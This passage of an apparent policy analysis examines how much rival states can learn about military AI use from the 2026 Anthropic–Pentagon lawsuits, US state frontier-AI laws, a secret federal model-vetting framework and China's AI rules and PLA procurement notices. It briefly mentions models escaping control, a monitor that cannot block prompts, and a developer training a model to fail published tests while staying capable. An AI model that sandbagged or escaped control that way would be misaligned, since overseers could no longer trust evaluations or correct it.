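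One substitute Deeks proposes is a law for the riskiest uses of AI, modelled on the one for covert action, which requires the president to approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. She also sees a role for allied governments and technology companies. Allies share intelligence with the United States and fight alongside its forces, so they can ask questions and refuse to take part. Companies know how their systems work and can object to particular uses.

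She is concerned with democratic accountability, and a rival government would not read any of the resulting notices. They might still reassure it indirectly, because a state has somewhat less to fear from secret weapons if it believes that the other side's legislators or allies would stop a reckless use. But legislators who learn of a covert action usually cannot discuss it in public, so a rival would have to trust that they are vigilant. Notice can also come too late. A waiver under Directive 3000.09 could let the military use a weapon in a war four weeks before Congress hears of it.

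Companies are the least secretive of these substitutes because they publish policies and sometimes argue with their customers in public. NSPM-11 makes it riskier for them to act as a check. A supplier that repeatedly resists the government's policies can lose its contracts, and it may not keep any technical means of switching off a system the military depends on.

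## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic sued the Pentagon over who decides how the military may use Claude, Anthropic's language model. The public court files contain details of military AI that no transparency law would have required anyone to disclose. The lawsuits are a good test of whether uses exempted from such laws stay hidden.

### From contract to court

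American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

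Anthropic's terms of use for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, which became known as its red lines. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language.

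Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

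Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. PBS reported that the government was not known to have used the label against an American company before.

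Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, one from 2010 and a broader one from 2018. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March, and the results conflict.

| Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, California | 2010 law on sabotage of national security systems | Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal |
| D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington | 2018 law on supply chain security | The court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one |

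The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court did not appear to have decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

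### What each side wanted

Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mainly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such work, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. He said the limits came from knowing how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

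The Pentagon objected to a company setting any limits on lawful operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department and also wrote its risk assessment, said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. He also feared that the company would make Claude stop working in the middle of a war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the administration, argues more calmly that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

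In the California case, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Government lawyers stopped disputing this and argued instead that the company could tamper with a future version. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a form of this argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions. It held that the 2018 law covers such a risk even if the company's motives are good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover subversion and deceit, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

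The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. The majority noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons.

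### What the dispute made public

Some of the information was already public. For example, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency had announced a deal for Claude Gov in August 2025. The table lists what the dispute revealed or confirmed, with the most firmly established items first.

| Information | Source | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|
| The military's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection | Court filing | Undisputed |
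| Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its red lines by technical means | Court filing | Undisputed |
| The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new Claude model before approving it | Court filing | Undisputed, but without results |
| Claude ran on classified networks, for tasks including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations | Company post | Anthropic's own account, in broad categories |
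| An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation | Official's court declaration | Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding |
| The operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor was Palantir | Press reports in the court record | Reported, not officially confirmed |
| Claude helped process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran | Press report | Reported, not officially confirmed |
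| OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on a "safety layer" for OpenAI's models | Leaked company memo | Contested, and from a competitor |

These facts are undisputed only in the sense that Anthropic's staff described them in sworn declarations and the government offered no evidence against them. No independent party inspected the Pentagon's systems.

The account of classified work comes from *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), in which Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on classified networks. He had a reason to emphasise how much the military relied on Claude, though the Pentagon could easily have denied a false claim. The claim about Iran comes from Fortune (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* is closer to an official source but less specific. According to its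 headline, the military confirmed using such tools and said that humans make the final decisions.

The dispute established much less about rival suppliers. In the February meeting, Hegseth said that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto. His statement is good evidence of what he wanted from suppliers, but not of what their contracts contained. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that OpenAI made a new deal with the Pentagon after the break. In a staff memo leaked to the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with his company, so a foreign analyst should treat it as a competitor's opinion.

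### How a rival might read it

Exempted uses do not always stay hidden. Anyone can now read online the rules that applied to a major military supplier, although none of this information came from the AI use case inventory or any other transparency law. *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), published in April by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported that the dispute concerned fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of US citizens. The article does not say how Chinese officials interpreted the dispute.

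The information covers the four uses that worry rivals most very unevenly.

Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, which is valuable for a rival state to know but hardly reassuring. The terms don't prove that the military used Claude to attack anyone, but a cautious government would assume that it might.

The press reports on decision support suggest that Claude helped with targeting data in a real war, but they do not establish how carefully officers checked its output. The filings describe how testers compare a model's behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Supporters of openness want armies to publish this sort of procedure, and it is probably the most reassuring thing in the files. But government lawyers also argued that new models could contain hard-to-detect vulnerabilities, and conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black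 box" model. A rival could fairly conclude that the Pentagon does not fully trust its own tests.

Neither red line dealt specifically with nuclear command. One protected only Americans, so it would not have reassured a foreign government even if the Pentagon had accepted it.

The part of the dispute about autonomous weapons probably did the most harm to the reassurance of rival states. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy, permits such weapons after senior review, so "all lawful uses" would include them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". A rival might then ask why the Pentagon fought so hard to remove a ban on them. The Pentagon says it objected to a supplier having a veto, whatever the subject.

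That answer is plausible, and it limits how much the demand reveals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival thinks 30 of every 100 governments like this one plan to let a commercial model pick and attack targets by itself. Suppose also that 27 of those 30 would demand "all lawful uses", and that 42 of the other 70 would demand it too because they dislike suppliers' limits. The demand would then raise the rival's estimate from 30% to 27 in 69, or 39%. The rival would be somewhat more worried but still far from having proof of a plan.

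The courts' disagreement also affects what the dispute reveals about the Pentagon's plans for AI. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the Pentagon thought the freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose was important enough to exclude a supplier it valued. If Lin is right, officials mostly wanted to punish a critic, and the severity of their response is weaker evidence of what they plan to do with AI. She relied partly on an email that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying that they were "very close" to a deal. News reports she cites also said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, while the dispute continued.

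### Whether a public quarrel is reassuring

The case can also be read more hopefully. Promising restraint is easy, but this dispute was damaging to both sides, and neither conducted it for a foreign audience. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. AI companies normally have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. Anthropic risked these losses by insisting that its model was not ready for lethal autonomous warfare, which makes the warning more believable than a marketing claim, although it applies only to the models of early 2026.

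The dispute also hurt the government. Its lawyers had to abandon the main technical argument in Michael's four-page memo, and a federal judge called its evidence "slim". The files are credible partly because they embarrass the people who produced them, and no government would stage such an embarrassment to mislead a rival.

They are more credible about the political system than about any weapon. They suggest that a supplier, a judge or a journalist may expose a military use of AI the government would prefer to keep quiet. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this makes secret cheating easier to detect without letting a foreign inspector into a base. Some of the people best placed to object also spoke up. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google, former service secretaries and retired senior officers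 filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

A rival state cannot count on such exposure, though. Lawsuits reveal the uses that suppliers refuse, but a supplier that accepts every term has no reason to sue, and when the military writes its own software there is no supplier to object. If another company had quietly agreed in 2025 to put its model in an attack drone, the public might not have found out. Foreign governments may worry just as much about uses that cause no dispute at home.

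The outcome may also discourage other companies from objecting. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a security threat itself. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's similar argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment, and the supplier provisions in NSPM-11 have since added to the pressure. The hopeful reading was therefore more plausible in February 2026 than in December, and a rival state that learned something from this dispute has reason to expect fewer like it.

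### Supplier usage policies as evidence

Most of the dispute was about a usage policy, an AI company's list of what customers may not do with its models. Companies publish these policies for ordinary users, but for a foreign analyst they have one advantage over model documentation, which is that they deal with end use. A ban can also reveal where a company thinks its product is unreliable. For example, Anthropic's policy bars applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready".

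An AI company's published policy may not be the one that governs military use. The military's version of Anthropic's policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, so an analyst who had read only the commercial version could easily have misjudged what American cyber units were allowed to do with Claude. Such exceptions work like a national-security exemption written by a company, and outsiders can't see how broad they are unless someone publishes them.

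A foreign laboratory could record thousands of refusals by the commercial version of Claude and still not know how the government's version, Claude Gov, behaves. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was not using Claude Gov. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

Even an accurate copy of the military's terms would be weak evidence of how it used Claude. Anthropic's red lines existed only in the contract. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Other contractors also stood between Anthropic and many of the military's users, which is why the executive asked a contractor, not the Pentagon, about the operation abroad. If an officer had broken the rules, Anthropic would probably have learned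 of it from press reports, if at all.

Negotiated terms can also change quickly. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions within a few months of talks, and if Michael's account is right, it was even willing to consider case-by-case exceptions to its red lines. The limits also apply only to one company's products, so an army that dislikes them can buy a different model. Some US states now require safety reports, but no law requires a company to keep a strict usage policy.

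A usage policy is better evidence of what a military may do with a product than of what it will refrain from doing. When a contract allows offensive cyber operations, a rival learns that the supplier and the military both contemplated them. The rival learns less from a ban on autonomous killing, because the ban is a formal restriction on one product and could change at the next negotiation.

Companies could make their policies more useful by publishing the exceptions they grant to governments, at least by category. Lin's public ruling already lists several categories of permitted use without identifying any target, technique or weakness. An enemy gains little from reading that the military may use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, though the usual objection to publishing exceptions is that it would help an enemy. A company would have more trouble persuading its government customer to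 agree than answering that objection, since the Pentagon could then no longer relax a limit without foreign governments noticing.

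## US state laws on frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois require the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish how they manage the worst risks. Some of these companies supply the Pentagon, so a foreign analyst might search their reports for information about the models the American military uses. None of the three laws exempts a model because a military buys it, but all three exclude lawful federal activity from the risks a company must assess and let companies remove passages to protect national security.

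### What developers must publish and report

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws repeat much of it word for word. New York first passed a somewhat different RAISE Act, then brought it closer to California's law with an amendment that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July and became the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

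All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days.

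Every frontier developer must also publish a model report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions" on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Some information goes only to state officials. Large developers send them summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The public cannot obtain these reports through state records laws. Officials compile yearly summaries of the incidents without naming companies, and must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

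| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
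| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| First yearly incident summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Lawful federal activity | Not a "catastrophic risk" | Same | Same |
| National-security redactions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

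The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A rival state can therefore trust a model report a little more than a press release, although these fines are small for companies of this size.

### The exclusion for federal activity

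Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder if a human did it.

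The definition then excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The same phrase appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators added it to SB 53 by amendment, along with other changes that narrowed the bill. One plausible reason is that the Constitution gives states little power to regulate how the federal government fights wars.

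This exemption is narrower than a scope exclusion because the company and its model stay under the law, and the assessment leaves out only one source of risk. That source includes some of what a rival state most fears. A developer must consider whether criminals or foreign spies could use its model for an unsupervised cyberattack on a power grid, but it can ignore whether the Pentagon might lawfully do the same. A foreign government can therefore read in detail how an American company tries to stop foreigners from misusing its model, but nothing about how Americans might use it against foreigners.

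Deleting the exclusion would mainly help with offensive cyber operations. The effect on autonomous weapons is less certain, since killing an enemy soldier in battle is not normally murder. Software that recommends targets to a commander would probably remain outside the definition because a human makes the final decision, and so would a warning system that misleads a president about a nuclear attack.

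The word "lawful" limits the exclusion, but a company has no practical way to judge whether a secret operation is legal. The Pentagon's AI contracts now call for "any lawful use", so the exclusion covers whatever such a contract permits.

The exclusion, read literally, does not cover foreign militaries. An American company that supplies the British military would have to consider catastrophic risks from British operations, even lawful ones. A Chinese company that was large enough and offered its model in New York would have to consider risks from China's military. The drafters may not have intended this, and New York would have difficulty checking what a Chinese company knew about China's military.

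New York and Illinois also apply their laws only to "nongovernmental" developers. If the Defense Department trained a frontier model itself, neither state would receive any report on it.

### What a company may redact

A company may remove passages from the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States", or to comply with other laws. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

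A company that tests whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent could black out the questions and the score, and explain that they would help a terrorist. A reader would still learn that the test took place and why the result is missing. Describing which safeguards failed could show criminals how to get past them, and fully describing how the company guards its weights could help someone steal them.

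The drawback is that the company decides which redactions are necessary, and no official has to approve them in advance. A company that wants to hide an embarrassing result from competitors may be tempted to call it a security matter. The required explanation makes this harder, but the company can keep it vague if a fuller one would reveal the secret.

### One model in two versions

Suppose a large developer releases a model to the public and supplies a modified version to US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. The modified version refuses fewer requests to find and exploit software flaws. It runs on a classified network that the developer cannot see into, as Claude did at the Pentagon. The year is 2028, so all three laws apply in full.

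| Document | Does the military version appear? | Does its use appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The rules cover it, but the company need not name it | No |
| Model report | Yes, if the changes are substantial and its existence is not classified | In general terms at most |
| Incident report | Only after certain accidents or thefts, and only to officials | Only as background to the incident |
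| Illinois audit | The auditor may see details that the public cannot | Probably not |

The safety framework applies to all of the company's frontier models. The military version counts as a frontier model because the laws add the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training. The company must therefore protect this version from theft too, but it does not have to describe what Cyber Command might do with it.

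The military version is most likely to appear in the model report. A company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available for a third party to use, and the laws contain no exception for government customers. The company should therefore publish a report on the modified version if the changes are substantial. But the company sets its own test for what counts as substantial in its published framework. It could argue that the military version has the same abilities as the public one and so needs no separate report, or it could reasonably decide that removing refusals changes the risk substantially.

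If the company does publish a report, it might give the intended use as "national security work" and redact the rest. The contract could allow offensive operations that the company forbids to everyone else, but the company would not have to disclose this exception because the report covers only generally applicable restrictions. The company also would not need a report while Cyber Command was mainly evaluating the model, since the laws do not count that as deployment. If the version's existence were classified, federal secrecy law would stop the company from publishing anything about it.

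A loss of control that kills or injures someone is a reportable incident under all three laws, whether or not it meets the definition of catastrophic risk. So is a spy's theft of the military version's weights if someone is hurt as a result. The company should therefore file a report if the model escapes its operators' control, disrupts a hospital and causes a patient's death. It has no incident to report if Cyber Command lawfully uses the model to shut down a foreign power grid and causes $2 billion in damage.

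The company might never learn about the hospital, and secrecy law would probably keep it from telling state officials who lack security clearance. Even if state officials received a report, a rival would see at most one more incident in a yearly total. The states can also let companies report incidents under equivalent federal rules. New York would still require a copy of the report sent to the federal government, but California would not.

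Illinois provides the closest scrutiny by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's publication rules and its own framework, and can read the full text of everything the developer redacted, which would include a redacted report on the military version. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get only a redacted copy.

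The audit required by Illinois law is a domestic form of managed access, because an outsider checks a specific point without publishing the secret. The auditor could confirm, for example, that a redaction was necessary, because the audit covers the redaction rule. A foreign government would learn that someone other than the company had checked. But it would have to trust an American auditor chosen and paid by the company, with no right under Illinois law to see classified information. The auditor checks the company's conduct and would not know whether Cyber Command had used the model to attack anyone.

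A rival would learn more from the report on the public version. The company must summarise its assessment of whether that model could carry out a major cyberattack by itself, unless it redacts the result. The military version comes from the same training and refuses fewer requests, so a rival can assume it is at least as dangerous. As with the EU's duties for model providers, a rival's analysts get some evidence of capability and almost none of end use. That evidence may also alarm them, because a company's warning to Californians about its model's hacking ability also shows foreign militaries what the Pentagon can buy.

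### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government has a separate arrangement for vetting advanced models, the details of which are secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a period of government review before a model's release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an article on the forum LessWrong, puts the review at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order also gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for these contacts with developers.

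The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, lists points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies have little choice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration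 had approved a wider release. Conner works for a liberal think tank that opposes the administration, but OpenAI itself announced that the government had asked for the limited launch.

Companies share information about new models with the federal government under this arrangement, but neither they nor the government has to tell the public what the tests found. Under state law, giving a model to the NSA for evaluation is not deployment, so a developer can do it without publishing a model report. When the developer later releases the model, its report must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers might then learn that a federal agency had tested it.

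The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework on 1 September. The group argues that officials are choosing which companies may release products, and who gets access to them, without outside oversight (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides agreed that month on what the group was seeking, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

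On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld that document under three Freedom of Information Act exemptions, which protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal or privileged discussions. Outsiders still learned more from this refusal than they would have from a scope exclusion, because they now know the framework's title, date and length.

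### Safety testing or military preparation

The administration has a serious reason to keep the tests secret. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) points out that advanced models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. A realistic test of these skills may use flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Publishing the test would reveal those flaws to criminals, and detailed results would show foreign spies which model was most worth stealing. A developer in a hurry could also train its model to fail the published tasks, so that it seemed safe but remained just as capable on other tasks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes a government benchmark that can measure dangerous capability as a sound foundation for model review.

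These reasons apply less well to the framework. Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse, the identity of the "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the programme. It did not ask for the benchmarks or any model's score. The government could probably have published the criteria for choosing which models to review without helping anyone carry out a cyberattack. The government replied that no part of the 60 pages could be separated and released.

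The secrecy also makes the programme's purpose hard to judge from outside. Testers checking whether a model can break into a power grid might run it against a copy of the grid's control software and record what works. A military unit preparing to attack that grid would do much the same. The NSA has reason to do both kinds of work, because it both protects American national security systems and spies on foreign networks. It reportedly began using Mythos in April, before the vetting programme existed. A rival could therefore suspect that the review period gives American hackers a 30-day head start with each new model.

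None of this shows that the NSA uses the reviews to prepare attacks. But if the administration described the programme as safety testing, a rival would have no more reason to believe that description than any other general promise. Conner writes that the secret framework provides no comfort to allies "or even adversaries".

The government could publish a rule that bars testers from passing newly found flaws to units that attack foreign networks. Outsiders could not directly check whether testers followed the rule, but they could watch for software fixes. If the testers reported the flaws to the companies responsible for the software, fixes should follow, and some would also protect computers in rival countries. A steady run of fixes would be modest evidence of a defensive purpose, though the NSA could still hold back the few flaws it found most useful.

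## China's rules for public AI services and its secrecy about military AI

China requires companies to file many of their AI services with the government, and the internet regulator publishes lists of these services. The rules apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover software used by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). For a time, foreigners could still learn a good deal about that software because the PLA advertised online for companies to build it.

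### Rules for services offered to the public

Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In July 2023 the CAC and six other regulators issued rules for chatbots and other generative AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Under Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the rules apply only to using the technology "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. They exempt companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". A bank whose chatbot serves only its own staff, for example, has no duties under the measures.

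Article 10 requires providers to disclose "the user groups, occasions, and uses of their services". This covers the uses a company offers but not what each customer does. Under Article 17, providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Inspectors can require providers to explain the training data and how the algorithm works, and must keep any state secrets they learn confidential.

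China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require companies to add a visible or audible label to much of the text, sound and video their AI generates. Companies must also add a hidden label containing the provider's name or code to the file's metadata. Article 2 applies these duties to "online information service providers" that already fall under the earlier rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, so the Measures cover no more of the military than those rules do.

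China added more rules in 2026. Ethics measures issued on 20 March require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up committees to review it, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. These measures seem less closely tied to public services, but the firm describes no duty to publish anything about the risky work. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July. *China's new AI rules*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links such products to worries about emotional dependence and manipulation, particularly among children and older people.

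### What a filing shows

*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing" requirement, under which a company files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its generative AI service with the provincial office. An app that calls a model someone else has filed needs only a local registration. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to a CAC notice about recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A live product must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

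The table follows one invented language model through four uses.

| Use of the model | Duty under the 2023 measures | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's public chatbot | Filing | The model's name and filing number |
| A travel app that calls the model | Local registration | The model's name and a number on the product page |
| A bank's tool for its own staff | None | Nothing |
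| A PLA unit's tool for ranking targets | None | Nothing, unless the PLA advertised for it |

A foreign analyst can see from the lists how fast Chinese companies are releasing AI products and which models they build on. The lists don't include test results, so they reveal less about capability than an American model report does. As with other countries' registers, a system's absence from the lists isn't evidence of military use.

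### How the rules leave out the military

Neither the 2023 measures nor the labelling rules mention the armed forces. Military AI falls outside both because it is not a service to the public. The statutes behind these rules, China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law, explicitly leave the protection of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, the body led by Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces.

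The Central Military Commission writes the PLA's secrecy rules under the state secrets law, which treats secret matters of defence and military activity as state secrets. China revised the law in February 2024, and the changes took effect on 1 May 2024. The revision adds a category of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. It also requires state bodies to protect data that become secret only when combined. For example, hundreds of requests for sonar software could together show what a navy has trouble finding, even though a single request might reveal very little.

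Outsiders learn less from this arrangement than from a written exemption. A reader of the EU AI Act can see how lawmakers defined the exemption for military systems and can argue over the word "exclusively". China's AI rules contain no such exemption. European reformers could propose deleting the clause, but disclosure by the PLA would probably need an order from the commission.

### What the PLA's procurement notices revealed

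The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the PLA's own published requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown's CSET research centre, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger collection, and had the model translate them. They then read a large subset and checked it against the Chinese. The study concentrates on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

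Some of the requests for decision support were for software to forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media. Others were for help setting military objectives or coordinating forces. According to the study, the PLA sees such tools as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, locating and tracking targets. Many were for detecting objects under the sea, which would worry any state that relies on submarines. The PLA also wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

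For cyber operations, the PLA asked for tools to trace intruders, lure them with decoys and test encryption methods. These methods probably included one that Japan's government used until 2013. None of the requests the study describes concerns the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

One notice called for a deepfake system that would collect material in at least ten languages and swap faces in videos. The labelling rules would require a company offering that tool to the Chinese public to mark the output, but they don't require this of an army that runs the tool itself.

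These notices are good evidence that a rival can see some exempted uses. They are weaker evidence of what the PLA does, because they leave out everything classified, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. Many budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests that these projects were experiments. Nobody can tell from a request whether the product worked or entered service.

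The researchers also chose not to count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several. They included cyber requests that may not involve AI, and they warn that "target" in some space requests may only mean an object that a sensor detects. They do not cite individual documents, because the notices are sensitive and no longer online. Other scholars can ask the researchers about their sources but can't easily check the findings.

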